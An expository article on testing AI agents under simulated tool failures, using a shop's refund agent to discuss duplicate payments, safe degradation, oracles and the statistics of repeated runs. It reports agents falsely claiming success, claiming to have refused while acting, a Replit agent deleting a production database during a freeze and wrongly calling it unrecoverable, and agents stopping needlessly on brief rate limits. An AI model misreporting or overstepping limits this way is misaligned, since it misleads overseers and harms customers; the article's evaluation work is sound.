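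The runtime replayed stored responses during the trials, so no model made any decisions. The experiment therefore tests the software around an agent and could not reveal the problem of a model rewording a retry. Xu designed the later trials after seeing the first results, because the original logs couldn't confirm that the lost or late replies had occurred. He also built the runtime, the simpler versions and the target database. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its code and full records are not public.

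### What a tool has to offer

Xu could give his database whatever features the runtime needed, but most agents use tools that other companies built. Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which every call can work as designed and the overall result still be wrong, and ask what a tool would have to offer to prevent each one. The refund examples here are adaptations:

| Anomaly | Example | What the tool has to offer |
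|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A retry pays the customer twice | A way to recognise a repeated action, such as a key |
| Missing effect | The agent closes the order, but the refund never happened | A reliable answer about the outcome, and a way for several tools to commit together |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent charges back a refund that may never have happened | A reliable answer before anyone undoes the action |
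| Residue | The agent abandons the case, but the refund stands | A way to reverse the action or hold it back |
| Premature effect | The customer hears of a refund that a manager then refuses | A preview, or a provisional hold |
| Contaminated result | A message cites a refund that another part of the task then cancels | Identifiers that show which actions depend on which, and a way to delay the final step |
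| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same order from the same old copy | Rules for the order of changes, or a shared coordinator |
| Phantom compensation | The customer spends the refund before the shop takes it back | Control over who can see an action before it is final |

Trofimov and Novikov support the list with argument rather than experiment, and they leave formal proofs for later work. The list doesn't indicate how often each anomaly occurs, but it does show that idempotency keys address only part of the problem. For instance, the refund and the order update belong to two different systems. Even with perfect keys, a lasting failure after the refund but before the order update leaves the customer refunded and the order open. To guarantee that either both changes happen or neither does, both systems would have to support a preparatory step that they can still cancel.

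Trofimov and Novikov surveyed the official MCP registry in July 2026 to see what publishers declare about their tools. They contacted 9,234 remote servers, of which 4,838 returned a total of 98,291 tools. MCP lets publishers state whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it interacts with the outside world. About 74% of the tools had at least one of these fields filled in, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in every field. Among the remaining tools, 53% had at least one field filled in.

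Even a complete set of these hints would not be enough. The hints can mark a call as safe to repeat, but they don't provide a key, a way to look up the outcome or the name of a tool that reverses the action. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the standard hints can't fully express any of the eight requirements. A newer MCP feature gives the agent a reference number for looking up a long-running task, but the reply containing that number can get lost too.

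The researchers read the tools' own descriptions but did not call the tools. A tool may accept a key as an ordinary argument, or reject duplicates without mentioning it, and the hints would not show either behavior. The survey therefore measures what software can learn from the standard hints, not how many tools are safe to retry.

### Should the model or the software be responsible?

A good argument for using the model is that it can work with tools as they are. When a tool's description mentioned a key, the agents in Li's study attached one in 98% of runs with faults, without a standard hint to do so. A general-purpose program can't easily work out from free text that a tool accepts a key. A model can also decide to ask a person, and it may understand that two differently worded requests refer to the same refund. The strongest models already made almost no mistakes when a lookup could resolve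 a lost reply.

That record depends on the model and its instructions. The two weaker models in Li's main comparison caused duplicates in 18% of runs with a lost reply. Every task ended with a request to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate for faults that a lookup could resolve rose from 29% to 51% for weaker models and from 4% to 7% for frontier models. A shop that relies on the model to avoid duplicates would have to repeat its tests after every change of model or prompt.

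The case for preventing duplicates in software is strongest when the agent cannot use a lookup to find out what happened to a write. Li also tested a fault in which the network delivers a request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success message. All eight models in the main comparison caused duplicates in 74% or 75% of these runs. The rates were nearly identical because the models saw no error to react to, so the result depended almost entirely on which tools accepted keys. When Li gave the tools keys for every write and changed nothing else, the overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%.

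However, software without keys can make matters worse. When a program below the model automatically repeated timed-out calls, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the program often repeated a write before the model was notified of the timeout. Another program checked before each retry and reported this to the model, but it couldn't detect requests still in transit any better than the model could. After receiving these reports, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help less often, and its duplicates on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

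The evidence supports dividing the work between the model and the scaffold. The model should decide whether a customer is owed a refund, and whether a second request is a new one. Once it has decided, the scaffold should create the key, write the ledger entry and control every retry, and the payment company has to honour the key. A person is still necessary when the company offers neither a key nor a reliable lookup. That person can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused one. The shop has to compare its ledger with the payment company's records to find duplicates the agent doesn't report.

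## Defining and checking safe degradation

Safe degradation means failing to finish a task while leaving the data correct or repairable and reporting the failure truthfully. Testing for it requires more than two verdicts, because a pass-or-fail test gives the same verdict to a refund agent that stops and passes the case to a clerk and to one that pays the customer twice.

### Five endings

| Ending | What it looks like for order 1001 | Safe? |
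|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | The customer has $40, the order says "refunded", and the message confirms $40 | Yes |
| Stopped with data intact, and reported | No money has moved, the order is unchanged, and the customer and staff know that the refund is outstanding | Yes |
| Left half done, but reported and repairable | The customer has $40, the order is still open, and staff have the payment reference | Yes, if someone repairs it in time |
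| Data corrupted | The customer has $80, or the order says "refunded" although nobody has paid | No |
| Failure reported as success | The customer has nothing, and the message says that the refund is complete | No |

A half-finished refund is safe only if staff are told about it. Otherwise a clerk may pay it again, so an unreported half-finished refund should be put in the same category as corrupted data. Agents often fail to leave such a report. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models tasks on test databases. In at least 20% of the runs that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of it, mostly because it reached its step limit first. The scaffold itself should therefore open a case for staff whenever a run stops early.

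Reporting a failure as a success can be worse than failing openly because it keeps people from fixing the problem. If the agent admits that a refund failed, a clerk can pay it the next morning. If it claims success, the shop closes the case and nobody looks at it again until the customer complains. But an agent that deletes every order and admits it does more harm than one that falsely reports a 40-dollar refund.

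Agents falsely claim success even when nobody injects faults. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* used a program to sort 1,730 failed runs of τ²-bench by the wording of the agent's closing message. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs. In telecom, the customer also has tools and can see whether the problem is fixed. This may discourage false claims, but telecom is only one domain and differs from the others in other ways too. The program's labels matched those of human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200 messages.

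### Three ways to check the records

An oracle for the refund task could compare the whole final database with one expected state, as τ-bench does. It could test only named fields, for example that a 40-dollar refund exists for order 1001 and that the order says "refunded". Or it could test a rule that must hold after any run, such as that refunds on an order never exceed the 46 dollars the customer paid. The three oracles disagree about the five endings:

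| Ending | Safe? | Whole database | Named fields | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refund, order "refunded" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No refund, order open, customer told the truth | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| One refund, order open, staff informed | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two refunds, order "refunded" | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| No refund, order open, customer told it is complete | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |

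Comparing the whole database with the state expected after a completed task marks a safe stop as a failure. τ-bench can use one expected state per task because each task was written to have only one correct outcome, but this is no longer guaranteed once a fault occurs. The tester could write a new expected state for each fault, such as an unchanged database for an all-day outage. A single state doesn't work for a timeout, because the agent may reasonably either look up the payment and finish the task or pass the case to staff.

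*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) still uses this method, comparing the final database with a single correct state in all 507 of its business tasks. In 30 of them, it also checks the agent's final response. It lists the fields that differ, so a tester can at least see whether a failed run omitted a refund or issued it twice.

A test that checks only named fields misses the second refund, because the first one already satisfies it. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found the same weakness in a benchmark of office systems. One task asks the agent to reopen a ticket and advance a change request that lacks a required approval. The agent should reopen the ticket and leave the change request alone. The benchmark checks only whether the ticket is open and the change request is still at the same stage. Khurdi instead compared the full database before and after each run, and counted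 any change outside a short list of allowed changes as damage.

Three of the models caused damage in 20 runs of this task, and the benchmark's own checks passed 18 of those runs. In those 18, the agents had made unrequested edits to other fields, such as the description of the change or its implementation plan. The original checks could not detect these edits. Some of them, such as an added work note, may have done little harm, so "damage" is a strong word to apply to them all.

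Testing only the rule won't catch the missing refund, since zero is less than 46. It would also pass a run that wrongly refunds the delivery charge, because the total refund would be exactly 46 dollars, which the rule allows. A stricter rule, that refunds never exceed the price of the returned goods, would catch the second mistake.

The safe stop and the false success leave identical order and payment records. To tell them apart, the oracle also has to examine what the agent told the customer.

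### Forbidden events in ToolSandbox

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, introduced an early way to penalise harmful actions. It defines "milestones", events that must happen in a run, and "minefields", events that must not. A run's score is its average similarity to the milestones, from 0 to 1, but it drops to 0 if any minefield occurs.

ToolSandbox uses minefields, events that must not happen during a run, mainly for impossible tasks. In one example, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it, so it should never call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored 0.

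For the refund agent, a minefield could be a second payment for the same return. An agent that paid twice would then score 0 even if it did everything else correctly. However, an agent that did nothing might also score 0. A minefield also covers only events the tester anticipated.

Researchers still use ToolSandbox, sometimes with a lenient passing threshold. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a run as a success if it scores above 0.55. With four milestones, a run that fully matched three and missed the fourth would score 0.75 and pass, so a refund agent could pass without updating the order.

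### A combined oracle

A better oracle for the refund agent combines three checks:

1. **Acceptable end states.** The tester lists every safe combination of payment, order status and open case. *Agent-Diff* (2026) adds a useful condition, which is that every difference between the starting and final databases must match something on the list, apart from fields such as timestamps. An unexpected change to order 1002 would then fail the run.
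2. **Invariants**, or rules that must always hold. Refunds never exceed the price of the returned goods, and an order never says "refunded" unless the payment company has a record of the refund.
3. **Truthful messages.** What the agent told the customer and the staff has to match the records.

Testers need the invariants as well as the list of end states because they will rarely think of every safe ending. A run that breaks an invariant fails without review. If a run breaks no invariant but ends in an unlisted state, a person should review it before the tester counts it as a failure.

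The tester can also check invariants during a run, after every write. With these checks, an agent that marks the order "refunded" before paying breaks the second rule, even if the payment then succeeds. The tester can therefore find the riskier sequence without waiting for an outage.

Comparing the first and last states can miss a wrong write that the agent later reverses. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an oracle that extracts every successful write from the run and compares it with a list of what the user authorised. The refund test should do this too, and check the records only after delayed requests have had time to take effect.

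The agent's message to the customer is the hardest part to check automatically, because a keyword search can easily count an admission of failure as a success. The tester can instead require the agent to set a status field to "refunded", "not refunded" or "unknown", and have a program compare it with the payment records. "Unknown" has to be an option because it may be the only truthful answer after a timeout. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* also notes that giving the agent a named failure state leaves a marker that a simple text search can find. The agent could still set the field correctly but tell the customer something else, so the scaffold should write that part of the message from the field, or people should read a sample of the messages.

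Agents can also falsely report that they refused to act. In Khurdi's approval task, one Llama model reported that it had refused but made the change anyway in 12 of 16 runs. A tester who read only the messages would have counted all 12 as safe stops. Khurdi used two other models to test whether the pattern was general, and it occurred in only one of their 16 damaging runs.

Customers may also press an agent for the answer they want. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests failure reporting in isolation, using 100 invented tasks in which something the agent needs has failed or is missing or out of date. Some prompts include urgency, a demand for a choice or a request to conceal the failure. A tester could likewise give the refund agent an impatient customer to see whether pressure changes what it reports.

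The three results are more informative when reported separately. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents create an issue and write a report in a test copy of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. To pass, an agent had to leave the right records, follow the required steps and give its final answer in a set format. Of the 1,879 runs with a known result, 318 left the right records but failed. In one set of 32 runs without faults, GPT-4.1 produced the right records every time but passed only 17 times. The combined pass rate alone would suggest that the model often couldn't do the task.

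Sometimes the test itself fails, for example because the oracle can't read the payment records. *AgentEval* (2026) keeps separate verdicts for partial, unknown and invalid results, so missing evidence doesn't count as a pass. The tester can then calculate the results twice, counting all the unknown runs first as passes and then as failures.

### Writing the criteria before the test

Testers should decide what counts as safe before they see how the agent behaves, or they may be tempted to excuse whatever it did. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* similarly recommends written acceptance criteria for each failure scenario, covering which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery should take. It also recommends running these tests at least monthly, outside production, and blocking any release that fails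 them.

A companion page, AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, adds that an agent should fail gracefully, give meaningful error messages, pass problems to the right people and cause "no silent corruption". AWS leaves it to each company to decide what these terms mean for its own agent. For the refund agent, the criteria might be:

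| Fault | Expected response | Acceptable end state | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund service down all day | Stop and open a case | $0 paid, order open, customer told that the refund is outstanding | Staff pay within one working day |
| Payment made, reply lost | Look up the payment and continue | $40 paid, order "refunded" | Within the same run |
| Order database down after the refund | Open a case with the payment reference | $40 paid, order open, customer told that the money is on its way | Staff update the order within an hour |

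The time limits matter because a safe stop can become harmful. If nobody reads the open cases, the customer never gets the 40 dollars, even though the agent behaved correctly.

### Weighting failures by severity

The Princeton researchers combine the frequency and seriousness of rule violations in one safety score:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation).

Rabanser and colleagues weight low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a run has several violations, only the worst counts. Suppose agent E commits a low-severity violation in 20 of 100 runs, and agent F commits a high-severity one in 5 of 100. Both score 0.95, because 0.20 × 0.25 and 0.05 × 1 both equal 0.05, which is subtracted from 1.

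The researchers leave this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes catastrophic harm in 1% of runs still scores 0.99 for safety. If safety were one of four equally weighted scores, those disasters would lower the average by only 0.0025. The researchers recommend treating safety as a hard constraint.

The reasoning is sound, but it also applies to the safety score, which is an average over runs. The weights make the problem worse, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, although it may cost the shop thousands of times more.

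Khurdi's severity scale has a similar problem. It rates each change by the tool that made it and takes the worst rating in the run, regardless of how many records changed. One run got the lowest severity rating even though the agent reassigned 189 cases it had not been told to touch. When the records contain prices, Khurdi also uses them to report the amount of money affected, which is a better measure for refunds. With either scale, each kind of failure still needs its own limit.

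### Agents that always stop

Testers have to report completion next to safety scores, because an agent that refuses every refund would get a perfect safety score and be useless. It never pays twice, corrupts an order or claims a false success. Khurdi reports pass^k together with safe^k, the probability that all k runs are free of damage. The agent that always refuses has a safe^4 of 1 and a pass^4 of 0. If another agent completes 90% of runs of a task, stops safely in 9% and causes damage in 1%, its safe^4 is 0.99^4 ≈ 0.96 and its pass^4 is 0.90^4 ≈ 0.66.

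Stopping too early is a problem. When an agent in Gupta's study tried to finish without completing the required steps, the test could give it one more turn, along with either a neutral reminder or a list of the unfinished steps with advice. The advice included reporting the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini passed 142 of 216 runs with the neutral reminder and 124 with the list and advice.

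In 20 matched pairs, the agent passed with the reminder and failed with the advice. All 20 involved a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds. In each case, the advised agent made no further tool calls, left the records unchanged and truthfully reported that it hadn't finished. Each would count as a perfect stop in a safety score, even though the agent only had to wait a few seconds. Gupta can't say which part of the advice caused the stops. GPT-4o mini is an old model, but in a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice in 17 pairs and better in none.

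A completion rate is a fair measure of an agent only if the task was possible. In one of Gupta's six test conditions, the agent loses its permission partway and can't complete the task. The tester should therefore report completion separately for runs without faults, runs with recoverable faults and runs in which completion was impossible. The refund agent should almost never stop early in the first group, and it should always stop safely in the third.

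### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable.

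It is much less clear what the agent encountered before the deletion. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after queries returned empty results. News coverage repeated this explanation, but the agent's statement doesn't establish the cause. A language model can write a plausible explanation from the conversation alone, and Lemkin's question, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, invited a confession: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" In their own tests, Kaya and colleagues rightly follow the rule that "the agent's account is never evidence." Confirming the cause of this deletion would require the log of tool calls and replies.

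A tester could still base a test on the explanation by declaring a freeze on a copy of the system, making a query return no rows from a table that contains data, and checking whether the agent changes anything.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options.

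The case doesn't fit neatly into any of the five endings. Right after the deletion, the data was corrupted. The agent admitted the deletion, so it didn't report a failure as a success, but it described repairable damage as permanent. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The check of the agent's messages therefore has to include its claims about recovery.

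Whether damage can be repaired depends on the system as well as the agent. Kaya and colleagues tried to undo the damage in their tests using only what each database keeps by default. On the database Cassandra, agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 runs, but automatic snapshots restored all the records. On ClickHouse, agents destroyed records in 68 runs, and losses remained in 18 of them after recovery. The researchers attempted these recoveries within seconds, and by default ClickHouse can restore a table only within eight minutes of its deletion.

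Backups don't help if the agent can delete them too. Kaya and colleagues describe two incidents from 2026 in which coding agents deleted a production database and its backups or snapshots, and the owners recovered their data only because the hosting company kept its own copies. The refund agent's shop should count a damaged order database as repairable only after restoring it from a backup that the agent has no permission to delete. The test should include a delay before the restore, as long as staff would realistically need to notice the problem.

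## Combining repeated runs with simulated failures

Suppose a tester makes the refund service time out once, and the agent fails the task. The timeout may have caused the failure, but an agent that fails 20% of its runs when nothing is broken might have failed anyway. To find out whether the timeout makes failure more likely, the tester has to repeat the task both with and without it.

### How much clean runs differ

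*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* shows how misleading a single clean run can be. Six models attempted 24 tasks with and without a fault, and a run with a fault counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Only 59.6% of the runs with a timeout recovered, but most of that shortfall can't be attributed to the timeout, because two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

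| Condition | Same end state as a clean run | Difference from the clean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% | |
| Wrong value in the reply | 60.4% | −2.9 points |
| Timeout | 59.6% | −3.7 points |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | −4.1 points |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | −23.4 points |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The study's explanation is that no retry can restore a missing tool, but it also reports that calls after the fault worked normally. If they did, some agents may have believed the message and never tried the tool again.

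The baseline has to come from the same agent, because clean runs agreed 84.4% of the time for one Claude model and 41.7% for three other models. Different end states aren't always mistakes, so a test of the refund agent should compare how often runs pass the oracle.

Some studies pair each run that has a fault with one clean run. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses one clean run of each task and one run for each type of fault that fits it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares runs containing a deliberately wrong argument with paired clean runs. Pairs are useful, but the tester has to count changes in both directions. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and the fault has no effect, about 16 of 100 pairs will pass without the fault and fail with it, and about 16 others will do the reverse. Counting only the first group would make the fault look harmful.

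### pass^k under a fault profile

With a fault profile, a run's success depends on both the model and the faults that occur. For one task, let w_f be the probability that the profile produces fault f, where "no fault" can be one of the possibilities, and let q_f be the probability that the agent succeeds when it does. The probability that a single run succeeds is

p = the sum of w_f × q_f over all the faults.

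If each run gets its own fault, drawn independently from the fault profile, pass^k is the average of p^k over tasks, where p is a task's probability of success in a single run under that profile. If all k runs of a task get the same randomly drawn fault, the probability that they all succeed is the sum of w_f × q_f^k over faults, where w_f is the probability of fault f and q_f is the task's probability of success under that fault. This sum is at least as high as p^k for the same task.

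Agent A always retries after a timeout. Suppose half of the timeouts occur before the payment and half after it. Agent A succeeds whenever the timeout comes before the payment and pays twice whenever it comes after, so p = 0.5. If the tester draws a new fault for each run, pass^4 is 0.5^4 ≈ 0.06. If all four runs share the same fault, pass^4 is 0.5. Separate draws suit a test of four refunds on different days, while a shared fault suits four refunds during one outage. A report should state which method the tester used.

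The variance of a pass/fail result also splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of q_f(1 − q_f) + variance of q_f.

The first part is the variation that remains when the fault is held constant, which comes mainly from the model. The second is the variation due to which fault occurred and when. All of agent A's variance of 0.25 comes from the faults. An agent that succeeds half the time under either timeout has the same p, but all of its variance comes from the model. Agent A needs a better retry rule, while the other agent needs to follow its existing rule consistently.

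To estimate the two parts of the variance, a tester has to run each fault at least twice. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when the timeout comes before the payment and 50% when it comes after. On average, two runs with the same fault will disagree 34% of the time, and two runs with independently drawn faults will disagree 42% of the time. The variance is half the disagreement rate, so the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from the model and 0.04 from the faults.

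### ReliabilityBench

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined repeated runs, faults and rewording in one experiment. (AgentFaultBench, described earlier, is a different benchmark.) The main measure is a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is pass^k averaged over tasks when the request has been reworded to degree ε and the tools fail according to profile λ. The experiment used three levels of rewording:

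- At ε = 0, the request keeps its original wording.
- At ε = 0.1, it has synonyms, different date formats or its conditions in another order.
- At ε = 0.2, it may also contain irrelevant details, a paraphrase or a correction partway through.

A reworded request should lead to the same final records, whatever steps the agent takes. "Refund the kettle on order 1001" and "I sent the kettle from order 1001 back and want my money" should both end with one 40-dollar refund.

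ReliabilityBench lists eight main faults: timeouts, dropped connections, temporary and permanent rate limits, partial replies, changed data formats, stale data and empty replies. The λ = 0.2 profile affects 17.5% of calls. Timeouts and temporary rate limits each make up 25% of its faults, partial replies 20%, and changed formats and stale data 15% each.

At each call, the injector randomly chooses a fault or none. If a retry can fix the fault, the injector returns an error message without running the tool. For any other fault, it runs the tool and alters the reply. Timeouts are among the faults that a retry can fix, so in this test a timeout never follows a completed write, and even agent A would handle every timeout correctly.

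The 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both from 2024, each ran as two kinds of agent. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, using each result to decide the next step. After a failure, a Reflexion agent also writes notes about what went wrong and uses them when it tries again. Each model made 480 runs (20 tasks × 3 levels of rewording × 2 fault levels × 2 agents × 2 repetitions), or 960 for both models. Another 320 runs tested types of fault separately, for a total of 1,280.

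### Testing the conclusions of ReliabilityBench

In the main result, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at a rewording level of ε = 0.2. Gupta describes the first figure as pass@1 in one place and as pass^2 without faults in another. The percentages match 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs, and each level of rewording has 160 runs only if both agents and both fault levels are combined. The figures are therefore single-run success rates, and half of the runs behind the 96.9% "baseline" used the fault profile.

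The drop of 14 successes is about three standard errors if the runs are independent. But each task has eight runs at each level, so two tasks could account for the whole drop. GPT-4o's success rate also fell, from 95.0% to 88.75%, which supports the finding, although it worked on the same 20 tasks. Rewording probably made these tasks harder, but the experiment can't show how far that applies to other tasks.

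Rabanser and colleagues also found that models differed more in how they handled paraphrased requests than in how they handled faults. This may not hold for failures in general, because in both tests an injected timeout meant that the call had not taken effect, which is the easier kind of timeout to handle.

The comparison between the two kinds of agent is weaker. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). The difference of 13.5 points is only 1.6 times its standard error of about 8.7 points, and even that figure treats faults in the same task as independent. Reflexion's notes may make recovery worse, as Gupta suggests, but the gap could also be due to chance.

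Gupta also concludes that rate limits do the most damage:

| Faults in the test | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial replies only | 78 |
| Mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

The 2.5-point gap between rate limits and the mixture is two runs. Even the larger gap between rate limits and timeouts is only five failures against one. If six failures fell at random into two equal groups, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Gupta suggests that a mixture may help agents adapt, because it did less harm than rate limits alone. But the three separate conditions average 77.3 successes, so we would expect the mixture's 77 even without such a benefit.

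ReliabilityBench also runs each task only twice, which is too few to show much about consistency. An agent that succeeds on a task 80% of the time will pass both runs 64% of the time and appear perfectly reliable. Gupta recommends expecting a success rate of 70% to 80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. That advice depends on how often real requests and tools resemble the simulated ones, which the experiment did not measure. The surface is still useful for planning a test because the tester must state all three conditions behind a success rate.

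### Many runs of few tasks

Suppose a tester runs ten kinds of refund 100 times each, and 800 of the 1,000 runs succeed. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the 80% success rate would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points. This is correct for agent D, which succeeds on every kind with probability 0.8. Agent C always succeeds on eight kinds and always fails on the other two, so all 100 runs of a kind give the same result. If its success rate is used as an estimate for other kinds of refund, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 13 percentage points.

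Most agents are somewhere in between. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes their position with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for agent C and 0 for agent D, and it can be calculated from two measures already defined:

ρ = (pass^2 − (pass^1)²) / (pass^1 × (1 − pass^1)).

Running n tasks m times each gives about as much information as n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. The more accurate of the two airline agents in the earlier consistency example had a pass^1 of 0.81 and a pass^2 of about 0.70, so its ρ was about 0.3. Its 130 runs on 26 tasks therefore gave about as much information as 59 independent runs. Running each task 100 times, for 2,600 runs in total, would raise this only to about 85.

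Ignoring such groups can make results look much more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

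Xu's comparison of runtimes under lost or late replies is an extreme example of how treating repeated trials as independent can greatly overstate the evidence. On that assumption, Xu calculated a probability of about 8 in 10^20 that such a large difference in duplicates would arise by chance across the 100 trials. But the trials came from only 12 cases, of which eight favoured the full runtime and four were ties. If each of the eight were equally likely to favour either version, all eight would agree with probability 2 × 0.5^8 = 0.008. Correcting for 13 comparisons raises this to about 0.10. The effect is still easy to believe because the simpler versions had no protection against repeats.

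A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks avoids the problem. The tester draws 30 tasks at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each task drawn. The tester then recalculates the result, repeats the process 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, automates this. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the 63.3% agreement between clean runs came from 384 comparisons. The interval would be about 58% to 68% if the comparisons were treated as independent, but resampling by task gives 53% to 73%.

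Resampling by task fails when every task has the same result, because every resample is then identical and the interval has no width. The tester can then use the 3/n bound, where n is the number of tasks. A shop that has tested every kind of refund it handles, in the right proportions, doesn't need to resample by task, because only the run-to-run uncertainty matters.

### A test plan for the refund agent

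The shop in this example has ten kinds of refund. The tester chooses three orders of each kind, with a different wording of the request for each order, which makes 30 tasks. Every task runs under six conditions:

| Condition | What the injector does | Runs per task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 20 | 600 |
| Not paid | Times out the first issue_refund call before the payment | 10 | 300 |
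| Paid, reply lost | Times out the same call after the payment | 10 | 300 |
| Service down | Makes every issue_refund call fail | 10 | 300 |
| False success | Returns "Order updated" for the first update_order call but changes nothing | 10 | 300 |
| Random | Draws faults from the shop's logs, at a higher rate than usual | 10 | 300 |

The clean condition has more runs because all five comparisons depend on it. The four fixed faults ensure that the dangerous cases occur often enough to measure, while the random condition can produce combinations that the tester didn't think of. In the random condition, the tester runs each task twice under each of five fault schedules to separate variation due to the model from variation due to the faults.

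*Bench2Robust* (2026) also combines fixed and random faults. It can block one of two equivalent tools for a whole run, or block every usable route, while other calls fail at random up to a limit. Blocked calls never reach the tool, so the refund plan still needs a separate case in which the call reaches the tool but the reply is lost.

Pairing keeps each task's order, wording and starting records the same under every condition. For each task, the tester subtracts the success rate without a fault from the rate with one, then averages the differences across tasks. If the true success rates under the two conditions vary equally across tasks and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. A shop comparing two agents should run both on every task under every condition, which is called a crossed design. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows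 that effects shared by both, such as a task's general difficulty, then cancel out.

Before each run, the tester resets the order database, the payment records, the outgoing mail and the agent's memory. The tester must also clear the payment simulator's stored idempotency keys. If "refund-1001-A" were left over from the previous run, the simulator would treat a new refund as a repeat and pay nothing. A Reflexion agent that kept its notes would carry lessons from one run into the next, so the runs would no longer be independent.

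The runs from all six conditions should be in random order, so that a change by the model's host doesn't affect one condition more than another. The temperature should match the one the shop will use. Miller warns against lowering it to reduce noise, because this can turn a 60% chance of a correct answer into a certain success and a 40% chance into a certain failure. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance between questions.

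**Precision.** Suppose p(1 − p) averages 0.11 per task, as in the earlier benchmark example, and the effect of a fault varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average difference between the clean condition and one fault is

√((0.11/20 + 0.11/10 + 0.2²) / 30) = 4.3 points.

The plan therefore has an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of about 12 points. Doubling the runs of every task would lower this only to 11 points, while doubling the number of tasks would lower it to 9 with the same total number of runs. Making five comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. A Holm correction limits this risk by testing the smallest of the five p-values against 1% instead of 5%, and the others against progressively looser thresholds. With this correction, the detectable drop becomes about 15 points if only one fault does harm.

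The plan is much better at detecting double payments, because they should almost never happen. If none occur in the 300 runs with a lost reply, the average rate on these tasks is below 1% with 95% confidence. But with only 30 tasks, up to about 10% of similar tasks could still have a problem that didn't appear in these 30.

To check the test itself, the tester can split the clean runs of each task into two halves and compare them as though one half had a fault. A clear difference would point to a mistake in the test, such as an incomplete reset. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model.

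### Stopping rules and extra runs

The tester should fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a shop requires ten successes in a row, and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The agent passes this test with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 35%. If the tester allows three attempts at the test, the probability of passing at least once rises to 72%, although the agent hasn't improved.

Other rules need to be written down. A run that reaches the step limit counts as unfinished and stays in the results. If the test equipment breaks during a run, the tester repeats the run and reports how many times this happened. One confirmed double payment is enough to block the agent's release. The tester should still complete the planned runs to estimate how often double payments happen, since the tests don't risk real money.

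Extra runs are most useful on tasks with mixed results. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one agent five times on each of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A tester could repeat those 16 to find out what goes wrong. However, five passes don't prove that a task is stable, because an agent with an 80% success rate will pass five times in a row about a third of the time. The tester should also leave the extra runs out of the main average, or the unstable tasks will count too heavily.

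### What to report

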